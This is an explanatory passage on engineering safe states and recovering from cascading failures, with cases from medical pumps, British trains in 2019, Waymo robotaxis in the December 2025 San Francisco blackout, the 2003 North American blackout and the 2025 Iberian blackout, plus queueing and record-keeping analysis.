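The supervisor has to work out how long the permission can safely last. In the invented case, suppose the patient enters the alarming region just after the last reading shows they are safe. The permission based on that reading may take 1.7 seconds to reach the pump, and the pump needs another 2.1 seconds to stop after the permission expires. The permission can therefore last at most 28.8 − 1.7 − 2.1 = 25 seconds.

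That limit holds only if the message arrives within the longest expected delay. If the network held a message for a minute and then delivered it, the pump could run for another 25 seconds based on stale data. A time stamp on the reading would let the pump reject such a message.

#### What the researchers checked

Pajic and colleagues first simulated the patient, pump, sensor and supervisor in detail. They used timings from the simulation in a simpler model, which they examined with a model checker, a program that explores every sequence of events the model allows. They report checking that the patient cannot enter the critical region, that the pump stops if the patient enters the alarming region, and that blood oxygen eventually rises again after falling below a set threshold. They also built a prototype pump and connected it to real devices where possible.

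*Toward Patient Safety in Closed-Loop Medical Device Systems*, an earlier paper from the project, found that a simple supervisory controller proposed in the literature could not guarantee the patient's safety under certain failures, but a more complex one could.

These results hold for the models, but real patients are harder to predict. Lee and colleagues note that the study used a simplified model of how the drug spreads through the body and assumed that vital signs change in proportion to its concentration. It used ranges of values to allow for differences between patients. But blood oxygen may fall only after harm has begun, when even stopping the drug instantly would be too late to prevent it. Measuring the carbon dioxide a patient breathes out gives an earlier warning, though the equipment costs more and is more invasive.

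#### The cost of false stops

A pump that stops whenever it loses contact will sometimes stop for no medical reason. Suppose the supervisor renews the pump's permission to run every 5 seconds and the network loses 1 message in 100 at random. These invented figures give the following rates of such stops.

| Permission lasts | Messages in a row that the network must lose | False stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
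| 7 seconds | 1 | About 170 a day |
| 12 seconds | 2 | Nearly 2 a day |
| 17 seconds | 3 | About one every two months |
| 22 seconds | 4 | About one every 16 years |

All four are within the 25-second limit, so the longest is the best here. Real networks tend to lose messages in bursts, for example when someone trips over a cable, so the true rates would be higher. An expiring permission still protects the patient from an overdose when the network is poor, but it can't ensure that the pump keeps delivering painkiller. *Dependability enhancing mechanisms for integrated clinical environments* reports that the pump research called for a reliable network with tight limits on delivery times.

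The sensor can also cause false stops, since a clip that slips off the finger may give readings like those of a patient in trouble. Starting the alarming region earlier gives the pump more time to stop but also interrupts more patients who are in no danger. Lee and colleagues say that finding the right boundary was beyond the scope of their study, but it matters in practice because nurses who see many false stops may stop trusting the system or switch it off.

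Hospitals have been slow to adopt such systems. The earlier paper found few if any products on the market that let one medical device control another in this way. In 2016 Lee and colleagues wrote that the idea had not reached mainstream practice, although pacemakers had long used closed-loop control within a single implant. A later review of systems that automatically adjust blood-pressure drugs, *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems*, still describes human supervision as essential on all current platforms.

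### When stopping would harm the patient

Stopping the painkiller pump is an easy choice because a patient can usually bear more pain for a while. Stopping an insulin pump is not safe by default, because too much and too little glucose in the blood are both harmful. Lee and colleagues add that a glucose sensor can be wrong by up to 15 percent, so its readings may not show which danger is nearer.

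Drugs that raise blood pressure present a similar problem, because the pressure may drop if the infusion ends suddenly. *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure* suggests that a faulty system could switch to a fixed infusion rate within set limits, instead of stopping, and sound a loud alarm. This gives staff time to respond only if somebody hears the alarm, and the paper notes that current pumps do not routinely contact staff who are elsewhere.

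A ventilator should normally keep running, but surgeons sometimes have to pause one so that the patient's lungs stay still for an X-ray. In some cases nobody restarted it and the patient died. For a ventilator, the permission to stay *off* should expire, so that it restarts unless somebody renews the pause. Lee and colleagues describe how to avoid the pause by having the ventilator send its timing to the X-ray machine, which then takes the picture between breaths.

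Two devices may also need to enter their safe states in the right order. During surgery on a patient's airway, a laser can start a fire if there is too much oxygen. Kim, Sun and colleagues (2010), in *A Framework for the Safe Interoperability of Medical Devices*, cite an estimate of about 100 such fires a year in US hospitals. If contact fails while the oxygen is turned down, the laser must shut off before the oxygen is turned back up.

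Their framework sends each device a short plan for the next few cycles instead of a single command. In an invented example, the laser's plan might be "allowed, allowed, off" and the oxygen supply's "low, low, low, normal". Each cycle, a device that receives no new message moves to the next step of its plan, and it stays at the final step once it gets there. One device may miss an update that the other receives, so before sending the plans, the framework checks that no lost message can produce a dangerous combination. This protects against an unreliable network but not against a faulty supervisor, because the devices would still follow its plans.

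### Trains that could not restart, August 2019

A device that enters a safe state also needs a way to return to normal operation. At about 4:52 p.m. on 9 August 2019, several British generators disconnected at almost the same time, probably after a lightning strike. According to Ofgem, the energy regulator, more than a million consumers lost power. Grid frequency fell from 50 hertz to 48.8 and stayed below 49 for about 33 seconds.

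Most trains kept running. But Siemens had programmed its Class 700 and Class 717 trains to disconnect their motors if the frequency dropped below 49 hertz, and they did so within a fifth of a second. The Office of Rail and Road's *Report following railway power disruption on 9th August 2019* (2020) explains that the operator was partway through a software update, so two versions were in use. Drivers could restart trains with the older version by resetting the battery, but trains with the newer version needed a technician to come aboard with a laptop.

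Siemens had a good reason for the stricter version. A driver who did not know why a train had shut down might reset it and send power back into a damaged component, which could cause a fire or an electrocution. The company therefore listed the faults that should lock a train until a technician had looked at it, and included low supply frequency. But the low-frequency shutdown was meant to prevent electrical interference with the signals, and that danger ended as soon as the frequency recovered. Siemens told the regulator that the original design restarted the equipment automatically at 49.5 hertz, and accepted that a brief dip should not have required a technician.

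The Office of Rail and Road points out that most faults on the list affect a single train. Frequency is the same across the whole grid, so all the trains with the same software responded at once. The regulator's report counts 29 locked trains, of which drivers restarted 7 and left 22 for technicians. Its conclusion, however, gives the number left waiting as 30. An interim government report quoted by Resilience First (2019) says that 60 trains shut down and drivers restarted about half. Depending on the count, roughly 20 to 30 trains needed a visit from a technician.

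The operator sent out 18 technicians at once and found more within the hour, but some trains were hard to reach. Two trains of another type were stuck behind the locked ones. The day's disruption led to 371 cancellations and 220 partial cancellations. The frequency was back to normal in under four minutes, but full service took up to 24 hours to return.

Ofgem attributed the long delays to "software flaws". The rail regulator found, more precisely, that each train behaved as its software required, but that nobody had explicitly intended the trains to respond together. It found no breach of the rules, because a note to the relevant standard lets trains disconnect when the grid frequency is outside 49 to 51 hertz, even though the standard itself extends down to 47 hertz. It also judged the overall effect smaller than that of an everyday local failure such as a fallen overhead wire.

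Siemens agreed to change the software so that low frequency no longer causes a permanent lock, and the regulator asked it to review every other trigger on the list. Engineers can review any device the same way by asking whether each lock protects against internal damage or an external condition. Internal damage may justify waiting for an inspection. After an external disturbance, the device can usually restart once conditions are normal, preferably after a short random delay.

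### Robotaxis in San Francisco, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many of its traffic lights. Waymo had about 1,000 driverless taxis in the city. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that when a Waymo car is uncertain how to proceed, it sends a request to a remote worker, who gives guidance but does not drive the car.

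Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, said the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and had passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. At some signals, however, the cars sent requests for a person to confirm that it was safe to go. The company had introduced these checks when its fleet was small. So many requests arrived together that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in traffic for an answer.

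In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses the service, Waymo (2026) reported few problems in the first hours after lights began to fail at noon. Requests rose far above normal at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended its service at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which they could not proceed without outside help. In over 96 percent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and staff retrieved the rest. Waymo adds that ordinary congestion caused some of the stops.

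The city's account is less favourable. SFMTA found 42 separate reports of problems with driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, so stopping new trips did not clear the streets quickly. One stationary car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another fully blocked a street while firefighters were on their way to a fire.

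Firefighters had also found a Waymo blocking traffic at the burning substation at about 2:20 p.m., more than two and a half hours before the surge in requests, so the backlog is unlikely to explain every case. City staff put service ahead of record-keeping that day, and SFMTA accepts that it cannot fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

Emergency services also needed to reach a person at Waymo. Dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly.

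#### What critics and officials said

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who works on automated driving, argues that a car whose fallback is to pause in a live lane, where a human driver would not, has not reached an acceptable safe state. He also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. An operator who treats each car separately might answer a request from a car that still can't move because the one in front is also waiting.

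Some experts first suspected that the power cut had interrupted the mobile network. Waymo instead attributes the problem to the backlog, but an earthquake could cause both a network failure and a backlog. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, called for backup remote operations. According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, she and Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, want companies to meet extra conditions once their fleets pass a certain size.

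The CPUC and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles looked into the event. At a CPUC conference in January 2026, Waymo acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company apologised at a city hearing in March. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars or to say when it would have more capacity. The authority's summary also lists over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that seems to be the number of stops, since only 829 cars were in the area.

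Waymo has added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also now mark an area as blacked out, so cars there need fewer confirmations. At the hearing, it described a new system for handling the most urgent problems first.

### How a queue for human help grows

Waymo has not published its staffing, so this example uses an invented fleet to show how such a backlog behaves. The fleet has 500 vehicles, each of which needs help after an average of 6 minutes of driving. It has 20 operators, who each take 1 minute per request.

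Once a queue has formed, the operators are always busy and send 20 vehicles a minute on their way. Each of those drives for 6 minutes before it needs help again, so the number driving at any moment is

20 × 6 = 120.

The other 380 are standing still, and 20 of them leave every minute. Little's law states that the average number of items in a queue equals the rate at which they pass through it multiplied by the average time each spends there, so a request takes 380/20 = 19 minutes on average, with 18 minutes of waiting and 1 with an operator.

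When all 500 vehicles are driving, they make about 83 requests a minute, four times what the operators can answer. The number of stationary vehicles reaches about half its eventual level of 380 after 4 minutes, and nine-tenths after 14. It then levels off only because a vehicle that is already waiting makes no new requests. A company that called in more staff only after receiving complaints would be far too late.

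The fleet's owner can add operators or reduce the number of requests.

| Operators | Driving time between requests | Vehicles standing still | Time per request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 6 minutes | 380 | 19 minutes |
| 40 | 6 minutes | 260 | 6.5 minutes |
| 20 | 12 minutes | 260 | 13 minutes |
| 80 | 6 minutes | About 72 | About 1 minute |
| 20 | 60 minutes | About 8 | About 1 minute |

Doubling the operators and halving the requests get the same number of vehicles moving, although each wait is shorter with more operators. Neither comes close to clearing the backlog. To clear it by staffing alone, the owner needs at least 72 operators, most of whom would have little to do on a normal day. Even with 80, about 72 vehicles are stationary at any moment, because every request takes a minute to answer. If each vehicle needs help only once an hour, the original 20 operators can manage easily.

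Reducing requests therefore looks like a much better choice, but the confirmations are meant to catch mistakes. Suppose, to invent another figure, that a car without confirmation would misjudge one dark junction in 1,000. Over 7,000 crossings, that would mean seven mistakes, any of which could cause a crash. Telling the cars that there is a blackout is a sensible compromise only if the information resolves the uncertainty behind their requests, rather than just making them less cautious.

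Every request for help also needs a time limit and an action the device will take on its own if nobody answers in time. A car could wait 30 seconds and then pull over if it has a clear path to the kerb. Operators should deal first with vehicles that block an ambulance or several other cars, which reduces the harm without changing the average wait. An AI agent that needs human approval for its actions can create the same kind of queue, so an owner who is moving one through stages of approval should estimate how many requests it would make on a bad day, when they come from every site at once.

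SFMTA wants the state to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, and the queueing example supports this. If the hypothetical owner doubled the fleet to 1,000 vehicles but kept 20 operators, the number driving during a blackout would still be 120. The other 880 would be stopped in the street, and each request for help would take 44 minutes.

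## Recognising a cascade and restoring service

A fleet owner who receives 100 requests for help in five minutes may not realise at first that one power cut caused them all. Control-room operators have the same difficulty, because a cascade first appears as a list of separate alarms. Once they recognise it, they have to stop any automation that is making it worse, isolate the parts that still work, and restart the rest without causing a second collapse. After service is restored, someone has to investigate what happened.

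### Seeing one event in many alarms

A dependency map can show whether several alarms could have a common cause. Suppose the invented hospital's control room receives alarms from a chiller, a lift and the server room within five minutes. If an operator traces each one back to the same electrical supply on the map, that supply is the first thing to check. The timing also suggests a common cause, because if the hospital has 24 unrelated alarms on an average day, three or more will fall in the same five-minute period only about once every 38 days. Software could therefore group alarms that share a supplier and arrive close together, as long as operators can still see each one.

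At the time of the North American blackout of August 2003, MISO coordinated reliability for FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility where the trouble began. *August 14th Blackout*, the official report by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, says that MISO's alarms showed that circuit breakers had opened, but operators had to look up which line each breaker served. They missed the alarms, and MISO discovered that the first of three important lines had failed only when it reviewed the breaker log that evening, after the blackout.

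#### The alarms that stopped

FirstEnergy's own operators had no alarms at all.

| Time on 14 August 2003 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 2:14 p.m. | The alarm software delivered its last alarm and then stalled |
| 2:27 p.m. | A high-voltage line tripped and reconnected |
| 2:32 p.m. | AEP, a neighbouring utility, called to ask about that line |
| 2:41 p.m. | The main server failed, and its programs moved to a backup |
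| 2:54 p.m. | The backup failed |
| 3:05 p.m. | The first of three high-voltage lines tripped and stayed off |
| 3:08 p.m. | IT staff restarted the main server, but the alarms stayed frozen |
| 3:32 and 3:41 p.m. | The second and third lines tripped |
| 3:42 p.m. | An operator told IT staff that the alarms were not working |

FirstEnergy's analysis suggests that the alarm program stalled on one alarm while new data accumulated and overflowed its memory. The backup server took over the program in its stalled state and failed 13 minutes later.

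The rest of the control system was still collecting valid measurements, so operators could have checked the grid by hand if they had known they needed to. The work would have been slow, because screens that normally refreshed every 1 to 3 seconds took up to 59 seconds while both servers were down. Pens on the paper charts drew flat lines, and investigators found no sign that anyone noticed.

AEP, MISO, PJM and a nuclear power station noticed problems and called the control room with relevant information. But when AEP reported the brief trip at 2:27, the FirstEnergy operator dismissed the report because his own system showed no sign of a trip. The IT staff knew the servers had failed but did not tell the operators. After the restart, diagnostics showed every program running, so they assumed they had fixed the problem and didn't ask the control room whether alarms were arriving.

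NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) criticises the operators for taking more than 90 minutes to suspect the alarm software. The criticism is fair, but FirstEnergy had also given them nothing to warn them if the alarm system itself failed. A simple warning system would send a test alarm through the whole alarm system every minute and sound a separate buzzer if two in a row failed to arrive. It could have alerted the operators by about 2:17, about 48 minutes before the first of the three lines failed. The test alarm has to pass through the same software as real alarms, because a check that the program is running would have missed this fault.

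An unusually quiet control room is also a warning. If alarms normally arrive at random, on average every six minutes, the chance of half an hour without one is less than 1 percent.

### Warnings before a failure

Ordinary alarms sound after a measurement crosses a limit, and researchers are training models to detect trouble earlier. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tests a monitor for robots that run on learned models. The monitor keeps learning after the robot enters service, and each check takes about 2 milliseconds on one core of a small computer.

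In simulation, the monitor raised false alarms on 8 to 9 percent of successful tasks in most tests, but on 19 to 37 percent under "compound drift", a harder test in which failures came close together. On one set of tasks, it gave an early warning in 48 percent of failed attempts, compared with 39 percent for a monitor that had stopped learning. However, a warning counted as early if it came before the shortest time in which the robot had ever completed the task, and by then the failure might already be irreversible. The researchers had too few runs on real robots to report a false-alarm rate for them.

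Suppose a factory's robots attempt 1,000 tasks a day and fail at 50. At rates like these, the monitor would give about 24 early warnings and 80 false alarms a day. That many false alarms might be acceptable if each one only slows a robot down, but not if it stops the production line. The higher rate under compound drift is a bigger concern for detecting cascades this way, because a cascade also produces many failures close together.

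A stricter alarm threshold reduces false alarms, but it can also make detection less reliable. *OT-DETECT* (2026), which covers attacks on cyber-physical systems, shows mathematically that raising its detector's threshold weakens the guarantees on how quickly it detects an attack and how few it misses. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026), which covers clusters of processors used for AI, describes a method that favoured detection over fewer false alarms. It caught every case of one type of fault but raised 121 false alarms, so only about 1 warning in 21 was correct.

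The warning time also depends on what is failing. In tests on Linux computers, *Understanding Online Failure Prediction in Linux Through Complementary Multi-View Explainability* (2026) found a median warning of 215 seconds for processor failures but only about 40 seconds for two other types of failure. An operator might be able to act on the longer warning, but the shorter one is useful mainly to automatic equipment.

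All these tests concern trouble within a robot, a computer system or a single plant, which is easier to forecast than a failure spreading between systems with different owners. *Resilient and Adaptive Autonomy Using Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Schaff, 2026) comes closer to the harder case. It describes software that Schaff reports can forecast instability in systems from a small circuit to a simulated regional power grid. He gives no false-alarm rate, so an operator cannot tell how far to trust its warnings.

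### Switching off the automation

Automatic equipment can keep making a cascade worse after operators have recognised it. During the AWS outage, engineers ended the connection errors by turning off a program that was removing healthy capacity. This was a good decision because the equipment being removed was working and could not hurt anyone if it stayed in service.

Switching off all automatic actions would be dangerous elsewhere. Spain's nuclear regulator reports that four reactors running at full power shut down automatically when the grid's frequency fell in April 2025 (CSN, 2026). Nuclear plants also have diesel generators that start automatically when the voltage or frequency of their emergency supply drops. If an operator had disabled all automatic actions to keep power stations connected, someone would have had to start those generators by hand to keep the plants safe.

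For each automatic function, operators need to know what harm it could do if left on and what protection they would lose by turning it off. The choices below are suggestions for typical cases.

| Automatic function | How it could feed a cascade | What switching it off would lose | Reasonable choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removing servers that miss health checks | It removes healthy servers | Broken servers stay in use | Switch off if many fail checks at once |
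| Reconnecting a faulty power line | Each attempt causes another voltage dip | The line stays off even if the fault clears | Switch off after repeated failures |
| Overload relay | Its load moves to other equipment | The equipment may burn out | Leave on |
| Emergency diesel start | It rarely does | The last source of power | Leave on |
| AI agent that adjusts cooling | It acts on bad data | Some energy savings | Switch off and return to conventional control |

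Restarting a faulty control system carries a similar risk. At 3:42 p.m. in Ohio, operators and IT staff discussed a complete restart. They decided against it because the grid was already precarious and they would have had even fewer functions until the restart finished. FirstEnergy learned that night that only a complete restart would fix the alarm fault. The decision was defensible at 3:42, but a restart at 2:20, before any of the lines had tripped, would have been much less risky.

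#### What operators need to take over

Operators need a separate switch for each function, so that they can stop a program from removing servers without also disabling a protective trip. They also need to see which commands are still waiting, since equipment may carry them out after the program that sent them has stopped. Switching off an AI agent can also leave a plan unfinished. If the agent has stopped one pump and was about to start another, both pumps are left idle. The agent's log should therefore show each remaining step, and a conventional controller should be ready to keep the process stable.

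The readings must reach operators by a route that doesn't depend on the failed automation, and there must be enough operators to use them. An operator who takes manual control of 50 loops and spends 30 seconds on each needs 25 minutes to check them all. If one of those loops can drift out of range in 12 minutes, the site needs at least three operators. A site with only one on duty at night should plan to keep local automatic control running.

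### Splitting off what still works

The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reports that the investigators concluded FirstEnergy could have prevented the wider blackout by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland. This would have meant deliberately cutting off its own customers when its operators' alarm system showed nothing wrong.

Deciding whether to cut off some customers to protect the rest is hard even with good information. Suppose the lines into a city can carry 900 megawatts and the city is using 1,000. Operators can cut off a district that uses 150, bringing demand within the limit. If they wait and another line trips, the whole city loses power. Counting only megawatts, cutting off the district is worthwhile if the chance of losing the city is above 15 percent. A hospital in the district would raise that threshold, and a risk of the failure spreading to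 other cities would lower it.

Operators have little time to estimate such a chance during an emergency, so managers should choose in advance the district, the trigger and the person who may give the order. They should also check that the part they intend to save doesn't depend on the part they would cut off, for example for its control signals.

### When a backlog stops a working system

Equipment that is ready to run again can still fail to recover if too many devices send requests at once. In a hypothetical case, 100,000 devices each hold a lease, a permission to operate that a server must renew every two hours. Normally they send about 830 requests a minute, and the server can handle 2,000. After a long outage every lease has expired, so all 100,000 devices send a request at the moment the server comes back. If a device gets no reply within 10 minutes, it abandons the request and sends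 another.

The server works through the requests in the order they arrived, including those that have expired.

| Minutes after the restart | What the server is working on | Leases renewed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 10 | The first 20,000 requests | 20,000 |
| 10 to 50 | The other 80,000 original requests, all expired | 0 |
| 50 to 90 | 80,000 second attempts, sent at minute 10 and expired at minute 20 | 0 |
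| 90 to 130 | 80,000 third attempts, sent at minute 20 and expired at minute 30 | 0 |

This is backlog collapse. The server is working properly and is always busy, but all its work after the first 10 minutes is useless. Doubling its speed would raise the number of successes to 40,000, but it would then get stuck in the same way. It would have to handle more than 5,000 requests a minute to escape by speed alone.

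The remedy is to clear the queue and admit only as many requests as the server can finish before they expire. At 2,000 requests a minute with a 10-minute expiry, that is 20,000. The server can then process all 100,000 requests in five batches over 50 minutes, and every device gets its lease. Smaller batches are safer and take no longer, provided the server is never idle between them. Devices outside the current batch have to wait without sending requests, and the operator can put the most important ones, such as those in hospitals, in the first batch.

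Alternatively, the server could check each request's age and discard expired ones. If discarding takes a tenth as long as a renewal, the server finishes in about 64 minutes without batches. Each device could also choose a random delay of up to an hour before its first attempt. The server would then receive about 1,700 requests a minute, which it can handle.

Engineers can look for such loops before an outage. *CSnake* (2025) describes a tool that injects faults into distributed software, records which other faults follow, and joins the results of separate tests into possible loops. Some reported loops cannot occur, because a program may behave differently from one run to the next or because the joined tests assume contradictory conditions. The researchers found that someone who understands the software well can filter out these false reports by hand fairly easily.

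### Restarting a power grid

Most power stations need electricity for their pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any. A black start is a restart without power from the grid. A station with its own supply, such as a battery or a small diesel generator, starts first. Hydroelectric stations are often suitable because they need little power to open their water gates. The first station then energises a line to another station so that it can start, and operators gradually add customers. This forms a small island of working grid that operators can later connect to others.

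After a long outage, operators have to reconnect customers in small groups. Appliances that normally run at different times all run at once when power returns, as the hypothetical air conditioners did after their pause. Engineers call this surge cold load pickup. A 20-megawatt hydroelectric station could supply the air conditioners' usual 12 megawatts, but not the 30 they drew when they restarted together. Operators therefore wait for each group's demand to settle before adding the next.

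Too little demand can also bring down an island. Suppose a hydroelectric station supplies 30 megawatts to a town and cannot run steadily below 10. A few minutes after power returns, the town's rooftop solar panels reconnect automatically and produce 25 megawatts, leaving the station to supply only 5. If the station keeps producing more than that, the frequency rises until equipment trips and the town loses power again.

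#### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

Restoration in Spain and Portugal began at 12:44 p.m., 11 minutes after the voltage-driven collapse, with black starts at hydroelectric stations, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *Blackout in Spain, Portugal started with 2,200 MW power production loss*. Operators also imported power from France and Morocco. By 3:30 p.m. Spain had eight black-start islands, according to Power Peak Digest. Portugal's transmission grid was restored at 12:22 a.m., about 12 hours after the blackout, and Spain's at about 4 a.m., about 16 hours after it.

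Those times are for the transmission grid, and some customers waited longer. Red Eléctrica (2025) reported that 99.95 percent of Spanish demand was back by 7 a.m., three hours after the last transmission substation regained power.

According to POWER Magazine, black starts failed in Galicia, East Asturias, Cantabria, Levante, Toledo and Andalucía, which had to take power from neighbouring areas instead. Some stations had difficulty starting, and operators struggled to keep islands stable because they could not control the renewable generation in them. They also couldn't see much of what small solar systems were doing. The grid operators' own voice links worked, but those at local distribution companies and power stations failed, which made each step harder to coordinate.

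Klaus Kaschnitz, who co-led the expert panel, considered the recovery "quite rapid", according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026). That seems fair for a total blackout in two countries, but the failed regions recovered only because their neighbours could supply them with power. If several of those neighbours had failed too, or the lines to France had been damaged, the same problems could have caused much longer delays.

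The panel recommended the following changes.

| Problem | Recommendation |
| --- | --- |
| Stations that did not start, and unstable islands | Realistic tests of black starts and island operation at least every three years |
| Solar power that operators could not control | Clear rules for when small systems may reconnect |
| Lost voice links | At least 24 hours of voice and data communication that doesn't depend on public networks |
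| Many organisations working together | Joint training at least every three years |

Twenty-four hours of communication would have covered this restoration with several hours to spare. The tests are three years apart, so a fault that appeared just after one could remain until the next. Digital Substation reports that stations should also repeat the test after significant changes to their voltage control or protection, which would catch some of these faults. The rules for solar systems may be the hardest to apply because they require changing the settings of equipment already on people's roofs, as in the German retrofit.

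The invented hospital's staff should also restart its systems in order, with power first, then cooling, the network, the servers and the building controller. They should test each one by having it do its normal job before starting whatever depends on it. To test an alarm system, for example, they would trigger an alarm and check that it appears in the control room, which FirstEnergy's IT staff did not do. They should restart an AI agent last and let it only observe at first, because its records may contain false readings from the outage.

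### Reconstructing what happened

Investigators need to put events in order, but clocks that disagree can make an effect appear to come before its cause. Suppose a relay trips at 12:00:05 and a pump stops two seconds later, but the pump's clock is four seconds slow. Its log will show the stop at 12:00:03, and an investigator may conclude that the pump caused the trip.

The timing errors in 2003 were far larger. ENR's *Unreliability continues to haunt the grid* reports that some simultaneous events were recorded up to seven minutes apart. Modern Power Systems explains that some recording computers had fallen behind and some clocks had not been set to national time. Robertson and Boston say that reconstructing the sequence of events took three months. NERC (2004) then recommended more recorders with synchronised clocks, which can take their time from satellites.

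A good set of records for a site with automatic controllers would include the following.

| Record | What it helps to establish |
| --- | --- |
| Measurements, with the time of each reading and of its arrival | Whether a controller acted on stale data |
| Trip settings and software versions in use that day | Whether equipment did what its settings required |
| Every command, with its sender and whether the equipment obeyed | Which controller or person caused a change |
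| Alarms, calls and manual actions | What operators knew when they made each decision |
| For an AI agent, the model version, instructions, inputs and outputs | What the agent was responding to |

Investigators need the agent's original outputs because running the same model again may produce a different answer. If the supplier has since replaced the model, investigators may not be able to run it.

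Restarting a computer can erase the evidence in its memory, so staff should copy the memory first if that takes only a minute or two and nobody is in danger. They also need the skill to examine the copy. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that IT staff at some organisations lacked the tools, documents or training to diagnose their own control systems, while staff at others diagnosed theirs very well.

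#### Records that belong to different owners

When a cascade crosses company boundaries, its records are spread among many owners, some of whom may be unable or unwilling to share them. The Electricity Forum's *In Big Blackout, Hindsight Is Not 20/20* reports that after the 2003 blackout, some companies submitted incomplete data and some utilities did not fully explain when and why their equipment had shut down.

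The same problem arose in Spain 22 years later. Red Eléctrica based its June 2025 report on its own records and whatever other companies had supplied by then. ENTSO-E lists formal letters it sent to the operator and the Spanish ministry asking for data. Portugal and France supplied their data on time, but ECO News reports that the panel never received some Spanish fault records and so could not establish why some generators had tripped. The generators' owners said they had no such records. There were also too few synchronised measuring devices to reconstruct the earlier power swings fully.

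Voluntary cooperation after an accident is unreliable because a company may worry that its records will help someone sue it. The panel tried to reduce this fear by investigating causes and leaving liability to national authorities, but those authorities can still ask for the same records. A grid operator or hospital can instead use its connection conditions or contracts to require each supplier to keep certain records in an agreed format and hand them over by a deadline.

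The panel wants companies to practise supplying standard records within 24 hours of a major event. Such a drill would also reveal which equipment records nothing, a problem that a deadline for sharing data cannot fix.
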